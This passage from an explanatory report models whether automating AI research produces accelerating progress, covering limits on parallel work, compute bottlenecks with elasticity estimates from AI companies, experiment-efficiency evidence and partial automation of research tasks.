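Their median values imply a β of 0.25, so r would be 1.2 if all the gains came as extra copies and 2 if they all came as speed. But at a β of 0.4, r would be 0.75 with copies alone and 1.25 with speed alone, so progress would accelerate only if more than half of the doublings came as speed.

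Speed will probably contribute much less than half. By Greenblatt's estimates, a million-fold increase in effective compute would give about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast. Leaving capability aside, that is about ten doublings from copies and two from speed, which gives a combined exponent of 0.33. An exponent for copies alone is then only slightly too low. A company might run fewer copies at higher speed if its hardware allowed, but faster thinking would not speed up its experiments.

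### A ceiling that better tools can raise

With a fixed λ, the model has no upper limit on the pace of research at any given moment. If λ is 0.6 and efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a workforce 14 million times as large would double it in ten minutes. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this kind of extrapolation implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

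A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because one copy of a discovery is as useful as two, whereas a company can double its output by building a second, identical factory. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Usable research input is then limited either by the number of researchers or by the number that the available tools can keep productively busy, whichever is lower. Trammell develops the idea in a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, but a simple version is enough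 to show how the threshold changes:

usable research input = min(cA, bA^κ)

Here cA is the automated workforce, as before, and bA^κ is the ceiling on how much of it the company can use. The constant b scales the ceiling. The ceiling exponent, κ, is the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of software efficiency.

If κ is above 1, the ceiling rises faster than the workforce and eventually stops limiting usable input. If κ is exactly 1, the two rise in proportion, so usable input is still proportional to A. In both cases the usual condition, r > 1, applies.

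If κ is below 1, the workforce eventually outgrows the ceiling. From then on, bA^κ takes the place of cA in the research equation:

(dA/dt)/A = θ b^λ A^(λκ−β)

Progress now accelerates only if λκ > β, or equivalently κ > 1/r. If κ is between 1/r and 1, growth in the equation still becomes infinite at a finite date, but later. At κ = 1/r growth is exponential, and below that it slows down.

The next table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, so r is 2 and the critical value of κ is 0.5. The ceiling initially equals the size of the workforce, and the first doubling takes six months.

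| κ | Each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the first 10 doublings | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 81% | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.75 | 90% | 3.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5 years | never |
| 0.25 | 111% | 8.3 years | never |
| 0 | 123% | 15 years | never |

The closer r is to 1, the faster the ceiling must grow relative to the workforce for research to accelerate. A κ of 0.34 is enough at r = 3, but κ must exceed 0.83 at r = 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's median. If r is below 1, research does not accelerate with any ceiling, since a ceiling can only reduce the amount of usable research.

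Trammell distinguishes three cases that correspond closely to these results. In the first, parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, and the conventional result still holds (κ ≥ 1). In the second, it improves more slowly than research input but faster than "the technological frontier", and growth still explodes, but more slowly. This second case corresponds to κ between 1/r and 1 if the frontier is measured by the research input needed to keep it advancing at a constant rate, which is proportional to A^(1/r).

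In Trammell's remaining case, parallelization technology improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth. In the simple version, this happens only if κ is exactly 1/r. Exponential growth requires less of a coincidence if the ceiling rises at a steady rate n regardless of A. Software efficiency then grows at r times n in the long run, as it would with a human staff growing at rate n. Automation could therefore make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

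### Idle researchers and better ones

A company can waste most of its automated workforce and still see explosive growth, as long as the wasted share does not keep rising. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves this for a company that moves automated researchers from improving AI capabilities to other work, such as safety. If the share still working on capabilities falls in proportion to A^(−γ), growth explodes only if γ < 1 − 1/r. This is the ceiling condition with κ = 1 − γ.

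At an r of about 1.39, growth slows to exponential if the company has diverted 47 percent of the workforce by the time A has grown tenfold, and 85 percent by the time it has grown a thousandfold. A limit on parallel work that left the same percentages without useful work would have the same effect. Diverting a constant share only delays the explosion. At λ = 0.6, the explosion would take about four times as long if nine out of ten automated researchers did no useful work.

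The ceiling also weakens the case for a high conversion exponent. If each doubling of A provides η doublings of labour and κ is below η, the workforce eventually outgrows the ceiling. The condition then becomes κ > 1/r, however high η is. So the η of 2 that Davidson and Houlden assume would not help in the long run if the extra labour consisted of copies the company could not coordinate.

It could still help if the extra labour came from greater ability, because a better researcher does more without needing another colleague to coordinate with. Trammell accepts that AI systems could become more intelligent and develop better research taste much more quickly than people can. Suppose that each doubling of A also brings m doublings of taste, each of which doubles the pace of research, as in the AI Futures Project's model. Once the ceiling limits the number of useful copies, the condition becomes

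λκ + m > β

With λ = 0.6, κ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, progress accelerates if m is above 0.2. If the ceiling never rises, κ is 0 and the condition is m > β, which is the condition for the AI Futures Project's "taste-only singularity". Trammell's argument is therefore strongest against models in which an intelligence explosion depends on ever more researchers.

### Reasons for a ceiling, and for a high one

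Even with a vast number of chips, a company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell notes that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a device so large that light could not have crossed it in the time since the Big Bang. But few people propose exhaustive search, and a company with good researchers might need to try only the million most promising ideas.

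The more realistic obstacles are sequential steps and coordination. In a training run, some computations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a company carry out more runs in parallel, but they don't necessarily shorten any of them. Trammell mentions faster chips as one remedy, but a company with a fixed stock of hardware would instead need training methods with fewer sequential steps.

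*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea a formal basis in complexity theory. It argues that some problems, including certain kinds of mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, require a chain of dependent steps that can't be run efficiently in parallel. The result concerns individual computations, so it supports the claim that sequential bottlenecks exist but doesn't provide an estimate of how many researchers a laboratory could use.

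A million AI researchers would be hard to coordinate because each would need a plan that does not duplicate the others. They would also have to learn from each other's results, spread out across promising directions and fit their work together. Trammell argues that there is a limit at any moment to how many can do this productively, and that raising the limit is itself a research problem.

AI researchers have large advantages over people when working in parallel. New copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. AI researchers would also presumably not leave to found competing companies. Their similarity is a disadvantage today, since copies of one model tend to share biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins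 might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

In the simple version, a one-time jump raises b and leaves κ unchanged. It doesn't affect the long-run condition, but it can postpone the ceiling for a long time. If the ceiling starts at H times the size of the workforce and κ is below 1, the workforce reaches it once A has grown by a factor of

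H^(1/(1−κ))

With H = 100 and κ = 0.5, software becomes 10,000 times as efficient before the ceiling has any effect. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, progress is by then 16 times as fast as at the start, and it stays at that pace because κ equals 1/r. Efficiency would therefore grow explosively for several orders of magnitude, then exponentially at a very fast rate. This fits Trammell's view that the usual argument for a technological explosion is incomplete, but that automating research will probably still produce one.

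The ceiling could also be too low from the start. If automation multiplied research input by 1,000 but the company could use only 50 times as much as before, the initial speedup at λ = 0.6 would be about 10 instead of 63. If κ were well above 1, the surplus researchers would gradually become useful, and progress could accelerate even with r below 1 until the ceiling exceeded the workforce.

An online commentary on the paper argues that AI agents may one day share their internal states directly instead of exchanging text, which would probably solve the coordination problem. Sequential steps in experiments would then matter more. The commentary also endorses some criticisms of the model by Tom Davidson, but argues that they apply to predicting when advanced AI will arrive, not how fast progress would be afterwards. Better communication would raise b, but it would raise κ only if it kept improving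 as the workforce grew.

### Measuring the ceiling

Historical estimates of r contain little information about κ. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held back progress more than a shortage of ways to divide the work. If so, past research took place mostly below the ceiling, and the data cannot show where the ceiling was or how fast it was rising. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* likewise warns that limited parallelizability makes it misleading to apply the standard model far outside observed conditions.

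Recent experience inside AI companies has the same weakness. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But the pace there had only about doubled, which at λ = 0.6 would take roughly three times as much research input. A thousandfold increase in input could still run into a ceiling that a threefold increase doesn't reach.

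Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time to work on it. The problem could be, for example, training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The fixed period matters because improvements also get harder to find over a long project, and an experimenter could mistake this for a failure to work in parallel. Fixing the period would not entirely solve this problem, since a larger group that made more progress would also reach the harder improvements sooner.

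A single round of this test would help estimate λ and the current height of the ceiling. Estimating κ would take several rounds with successively better AI systems. Suppose adding agents stopped helping beyond 100 with one system, and beyond 500 with a later system whose software was ten times as efficient. The ceiling would have risen fivefold for a tenfold gain in A, so κ would be about 0.7. Acceleration would then require an r above roughly 1.43.

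AI agents can already make progress on a task of this kind. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a NanoGPT training-speed challenge. The best model, Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap to the human record, while GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent. These results compare models, not groups of different sizes, so they show that the task can distinguish better researchers from worse ones but not how much adding researchers helps.

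*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on larger groups. In its experiments, agents with no assigned roles communicated through a shared directory while working on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A group of communicating agents matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. This advantage grew with the size of the group, which suggests that communication also makes the returns to extra agents diminish more slowly. An advantage that stayed the same at every group size would instead resemble a one-time jump in b.

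Groups of four also did well on tasks closer to research. One group compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. However, Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when compute is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. A company with a fixed supply of chips and millions of automated researchers could easily face both conditions. It would also have to coordinate far more agents than the groups of four tested.

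Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, is much more pessimistic about the available experiments. Naam argues that adding agents often speeds up work but helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. As an example of weak returns, Naam notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured research input and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. Neither assumption is safe, since chips also limit the number of experiments, and better-chosen experiments can be worth more.

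Naam also extends curves from small experiments to a billion agents, which is as risky as extending a fixed λ that far. With λ fixed at 0.3, a billion agents would work about 500 times as fast as one. If the curve instead levels off after a hundred agents, a billion would work at about the same speed as a hundred.

Trammell's longer paper suggests studying the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT's training, which would provide evidence without running large groups of agents. If many of these improvements work independently of each other, separate teams could have found them simultaneously. If most work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and a larger workforce would have saved much less time.

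## Condition when experiments need compute

Even automated researchers that coordinate well have to test their ideas, and testing a new training method usually means training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. The basic model omits this compute because it treats research input, E, as labour alone. If research also needs compute for experiments and the company adds no chips, better software increases the supply of labour but not necessarily the number of experiments.

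Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives the example of a company that runs automated researchers on a fifth of its chips and experiments on the rest. Each researcher would have four times as much computation for experiments as for its own thinking. Once better software had doubled the number of researchers, each would have half as much computation for experiments as before. The effect on progress depends on how well the extra thinking can make up for this reduction.

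### The multiplicative form

The simplest way to combine the two inputs is to multiply them:

E = C^p L^(1−p)

Here L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments (earlier, C stood for cumulative research input). The exponent p is the percentage by which E rises when C rises by 1 percent, and is unrelated to the p in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Doubling both inputs doubles E, but if p is 0.4, doubling labour alone raises E by only 52 percent.

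Under full automation L is cA, as before. Putting this into the idea production function gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ c^((1−p)λ) C^(pλ) A^((1−p)λ−β)

so progress accelerates if

(1 − p)λ/β > 1

In other words, r must exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 at p = 0.2, 1.67 at p = 0.4 and 3 at p = 2/3. Fixed compute raises the threshold, but a company above it can still accelerate indefinitely. This is because, in this form, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments.

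### Greenblatt's estimate

In an online discussion, Greenblatt proposed rough figures for language models. Software efficiency had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and hardware by a factor of 4. The research workforce had been doubling each year, which he treated as equivalent to the same staff working 1.6 times as fast. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress 2.5 times more slowly. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this makes p about 0.4.

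If labour alone had produced an efficiency gain of 3.5 times a year, r would be ln 3.5/ln 1.6, or about 2.7. With compute included, research input grew by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3 times a year, so r is ln 3.5/ln 2.3, or 1.5. Freezing compute multiplies this by 0.6, which gives 0.9. Accounting for compute lowers the estimate twice, because compute produced some of the past progress and because it then stops growing.

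Greenblatt's first calculation contained an algebraic mistake and gave a result above the threshold. A reader reworked it with Erdil and colleagues' equation and got 0.9, and Greenblatt accepted the correction. The result is 0.79 if efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year and 0.99 if it grew by a factor of 4. It is even more sensitive to the guess behind p, as the next table shows for efficiency growth by a factor of 3.5 a year.

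| Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | p | r | (1 − p)r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 4.6 times | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The threshold is a slowdown by a factor of 2.3, but researchers asked to imagine a slowdown can't estimate it precisely enough to distinguish 2.3 from 2.5.

The bottom row uses the value of p that Ho and Whitfill took from company budgets, since in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its exponent. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59 percent of the total. When they counted only research staff and included staff equity, compute's share rose to about 75 percent, and they settled on two-thirds. With p at two-thirds, their central estimates of r for three subfields of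 AI fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

Greenblatt later revised the result upward, from 0.9 to 1.8, by replacing the assumed conversion exponent, η, of 1 with Davidson's value of 2. However, Davidson was counting parallel copies, whereas the labour figure of 1.6 measures working speed. By Greenblatt's own conversion, two doublings of copies equal only 1.4 doublings of speed, so a consistent calculation gives about 1.3, which is still above the threshold. Greenblatt had put the chance that a software intelligence explosion (one that takes effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend) is feasible at about 50 percent, and tentatively raised it to 60 percent after the exchange.

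### When labour cannot replace experiments

The multiplicative form assumes that labour never loses its power to replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu relax this with a formula that economists call the constant elasticity of substitution function:

E = [pC^ρ + (1 − p)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The condition for acceleration depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

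| σ | Research input as labour grows and compute stays fixed | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Eventually proportional to L | λ/β > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Proportional to L^(1−p) | (1 − p)λ/β > 1 |
| Below 1 | Approaches a fixed limit | φ > 1, meaning β < 0 |

The limit in the bottom row is easiest to see at σ = 0.5 and p = 0.5, where the formula describes a researcher who spends half the day thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish. Thinking ten times as fast makes the researcher 1.8 times as productive, and thinking a hundred times as fast makes the researcher 1.98 times as productive. Productivity never quite doubles, because the experiments still take just as long.

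In general, ρ is negative when σ is below 1, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research input approaches p^(1/ρ)C. Once it is close to this limit, the idea production function becomes

(dA/dt)/A = θ p^(λ/ρ) C^λ A^(−β)

The equation no longer contains labour, so the only effect of better software is to make further improvements harder to find. Growth slows whenever β is positive, however large r is. It can accelerate only if β is negative, but then a fixed staff of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

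The sharp division at σ = 1 matters only in the distant future. When p = 0.5 and σ = 0.99, the limit on research input is about 2^99 times its starting value. No company could come close to that limit, so in practice the multiplicative condition would apply.

When σ is further below 1, progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. At any moment, progress accelerates if and only if r times the percentage gain in E from 1 percent more labour exceeds 1. This gain is always 1 − p in the multiplicative form, but it falls as labour grows when σ is below 1. For example, if p is 0.5, σ is 0.83 and r is 3, the product starts at 1.5 and drops to 1 after five doublings of labour.

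### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If companies minimise their costs, the slope of this relationship is σ.

Their compute version uses raw computing power as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their costs fell. This happens when the inputs are good substitutes, and the estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34).

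The frontier version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. These models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Labour's share of costs fell, whereas it would have risen if companies could easily replace experiments with labour. The two therefore look like strong complements here, and the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

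| Data and method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 in the compute version is below 1, which implies a limit on research input. At p = 0.5 the limit would be about 325 times the starting value, far less restrictive than the limit with σ near zero.

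One statistical argument favours the frontier version. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely. In an earlier online version of their paper, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier version for this reason if they had to. They also said the argument is far from conclusive, because adding a variable can make an estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

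The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the frontier estimate of σ depends entirely on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The headcounts include staff outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

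A reader of the online version pointed out that the estimated research compute for OpenAI would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024. An error of this size would not bias σ if it were unrelated to prices, but Whitfill agreed that it should make people less certain of the result. The estimates are best read as showing how much depends on the choice between computing power and near-frontier experiments, and they provide little evidence about which choice is right.

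### Making fixed compute go further

Both versions hold experimental compute fixed, but better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

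Suppose that each doubling of A brings ψ doublings in the useful experimental work that a chip can do. If ψ is 1, labour and experiments grow in proportion, so E is proportional to A whatever the value of σ, and the basic condition, r > 1, applies again. If σ is below 1 and ψ is between 0 and 1, experiments grow more slowly than labour and eventually determine research input. Progress then accelerates only if

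ψ > 1/r

This condition has the same form as the one for a ceiling on parallel work, with ψ in place of κ. If r is 2, experimental work per chip must double at least once for every two doublings of software efficiency.

Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument for their compute version, provided that the same software progress helps both the experiments and the automated researchers. The argument fails in their frontier version because better software makes the largest training run more effective by the same proportion as the experiments, so the number of experiments near that scale stays the same and ψ is 0. A company could avoid this by pausing the training of more capable models and experimenting on existing ones, since those experiments would need less and less compute. It would then mainly gain more and faster AI researchers.

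The alternative is to learn from experiments much smaller than the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this in their model. If a company can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. But a constant factor does not change the condition. To change it, extrapolation has to keep improving as software does, so that ever smaller experiments are enough. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scales.

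Forethought also argues from history that software progress doesn't strictly need near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer experiments at that scale. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed. The argument counts against a σ near zero, though less than it seems to, because larger hardware was also making new easy improvements possible.

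Choosing better experiments could also raise ψ. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this by having AI models design experiments for eight research tasks, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them on a single chip. It compared the chip time each model needed to reach a given score with the time needed by the best of at least two human experts. The expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Opus 5.5, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio had doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

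A doubling time in months has to be converted into a value of ψ, because the models improved through larger training runs as well as better software. For a rough conversion, suppose training compute grew fourfold a year and training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months. Effective compute then doubled every 2.6 months, and each time it did, the multiplier doubled 0.86 times. If software gains improve the choice of experiments as much as hardware gains do, ψ is at least 0.86 and acceleration requires an r above 1.17. The slower trend before December 2025 gives a ψ of 0.18, and r would have to exceed 5.4.

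The recent trend may not carry over to research at AI companies. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick and reliable scoring, and when they withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half. The models' final scores, as opposed to their speed in reaching a given score, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no recent acceleration. None of the 540 solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. Better selection and tuning can save a lot of compute, but the savings may run out if later progress depends on new ideas.

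The same study tested whether models can predict a result without running the experiment, which would be the most direct substitute for compute. The models' error was about halfway between the error from guessing the previous score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

### Ceilings borrowed from other industries

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, the debate relied on estimates of σ from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a similar value in AI research would end any software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

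Forethought converts such estimates into a maximum speed of progress, assuming that p is 0.5 and that the pace is proportional to research input (λ = 1). At a ρ of −0.2 (σ of 0.83), an unlimited number of perfect researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. The next table shows the pace of progress relative to its starting value, without accounting for rising difficulty.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
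|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

These ceilings also depend heavily on p. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is about 98 if p is 0.4, as in Greenblatt's estimate, and under 8 if p is two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's.

Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that the manufacturing figures apply. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation would change the ratio of labour to compute by orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think very quickly might find such methods within weeks.

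He also mentions that enough AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could replace compute entirely. This doesn't help when the stock of chips is fixed, because the researchers also run on chips and would do the arithmetic less efficiently.

Greenblatt objects to the formula on historical grounds. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has not shrunk. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against a low σ for raw compute, but a less persuasive one for near-frontier experiments, whose number has not grown in the same way.

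Greenblatt therefore added a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's computers whose staff think a tenth as fast, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. If this company would progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better researchers to stop at exactly today's human level. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can answer that today's researchers ask for more compute, while the slow company could not use more. That is some evidence that compute already limits progress, but it does not show that the limit is close.

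Davidson concludes that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. He infers that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion, since the columns of the table differ little at first. But replacing thousands of researchers with millions would immediately put a company in the 1,000-fold row, where the pace at σ = 0.83 is a third of the pace at σ = 1. From there, 1 percent more labour adds only 0.2 percent to research input, so progress would accelerate further only if r were above 5.

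### How much progress fits under a ceiling

A ceiling rules out acceleration without end, but it can leave room for a large burst. Suppose that unlimited labour immediately raises the pace to M times its old value, g_old, and that nothing raises the ceiling afterwards. Rising difficulty then slows progress, and the number of times software efficiency doubles in a time t is

(1/β) log₂(1 + βM g_old t)

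The next table applies this to the first year, assuming that efficiency previously doubled every 4.5 months, or 2.7 times a year. Actual progress would be lower because labour is always limited.

| Ceiling on the pace (M) | Doublings in the first year, β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 5.7 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 32 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| 102 | 13.1 | 22.3 |

These ceilings span most of the range that Davidson reports for other industries. A ceiling of 2 allows almost no gain, while a ceiling of 32 allows up to four years of software progress in the first year at β = 0.5, and six years at β = 0.25. Manufacturing's ceiling of 5.7 allows two or three years of progress.

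Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. That takes 16.6 doublings, slightly more than a ceiling of 32 allows even at β = 0.25. With the same ceiling and β, the maximum would be 18 doublings if efficiency had been doubling every three months beforehand. An explosion this large therefore needs a ceiling of at least about 30 and slowly rising difficulty, unless better software also lets the same compute support more experiments.

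## Condition when automation is still partial

The conditions so far assume that AI systems do every task in AI research, but in late 2026 people still did part of the work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that in August Claude did none of Anthropic's measured research and development work fully autonomously.

The human steps can take up much of the time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude spends about 80 percent of its sessions waiting for human input. In such a session, an infinitely fast Claude would cut the total time by a fifth, while instant human replies would cut it by four fifths. Waiting probably slows research as a whole less than this, because one person can run several sessions at once.

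Tadepalli derives a condition for sustained acceleration when people always do some of the work. The cost of running the AI systems and the share of work that only people can do must both fall fast enough.

### Research as a set of tasks

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

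The alternative model divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and a fixed human staff, L, does the rest. On the tasks AI can do, human and AI work are interchangeable. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other (their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1). For example, extra programming, even a lot of it, only partly makes up for a shortage of people to decide what to program.

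Both the share of tasks and the supply of AI labour depend on A, which here means the general level of AI technology:

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

X = cA^η

X is automated research labour, measured in equivalent human researchers, and c depends on the fixed stock of chips. η is the same conversion exponent as before. The capability exponent, μ, determines how fast human-only work shrinks as A grows. If μ is 0.5, each doubling of A removes 29 percent of the remaining human-only work. The share α approaches 1 but never reaches it.

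If the company divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, research input is

E = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

as long as there is enough AI labour for all the tasks AI can do. If there is too little, some people go back to those tasks and E is simply L + X. The next table shows research input relative to what the human staff would supply alone, at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

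| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the top row, a hundred times as much AI labour raises research input by only a third. In the column where AI labour is 10 times the human staff, going from 90 to 99 percent automation adds nothing. Research input becomes very large only when both AI labour and the automated share of the work are very large.

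In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models research in any field using similar quantities: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks.

### Why there are two conditions

Research input can never exceed the total supply of labour, L + X. Nor can it exceed the amount the company would get from unlimited AI labour, which is

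L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the whole human staff can work on the other 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If work on one task could not substitute for work on another (σ = 0), research input could rise at most tenfold. At σ = 0.61 the limit is 366-fold, because abundant AI work on some tasks partly compensates for scarce human work on others.

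Since 1 − α equals A^(−μ), the limit set by human work grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The total supply of labour eventually grows in proportion to A^η. In the long run E follows whichever grows more slowly, so it is proportional to A^m, where m is the smaller of η and μ/(1−σ). Putting this into the idea production function gives

(dA/dt)/A is proportional to A^(λm−β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if λm > β, which requires both

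efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The smaller of the two decides the long-run result, in the same way as r does in the basic model.

If only the efficiency condition holds, the company gets more and more AI labour, but the human-only tasks shrink too slowly and determine the pace of progress. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after Baumol's observation that the slowest-improving activities come to dominate an economy's costs.

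If only the capability condition holds, AI takes over tasks quickly but the company does not get enough extra AI labour to do them. The same chips must cover more kinds of work, so each task gets less computation. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the population is fixed and progress slows.

The efficiency half of the condition is the basic condition that applied under full automation. Since r = λ/β, efficiency returns are ηr, and the requirement is ηr > 1. The technology level has no natural units, so one can measure it by running efficiency, which sets η to 1 and reduces the requirement to r > 1. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought starts from full automation, where no human-only tasks remain and so there is no second condition.

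Capability returns are μr/(1−σ). For these to exceed 1 at r = 1.2 and σ = 0.61, μ must exceed 0.325, so each doubling of A has to remove at least 20 percent of the remaining human-only work, or at least 44 percent if σ is 0. Research can therefore accelerate indefinitely without being fully automated, as long as the human-only work keeps shrinking fast enough.

### Acceleration that comes from handing over tasks

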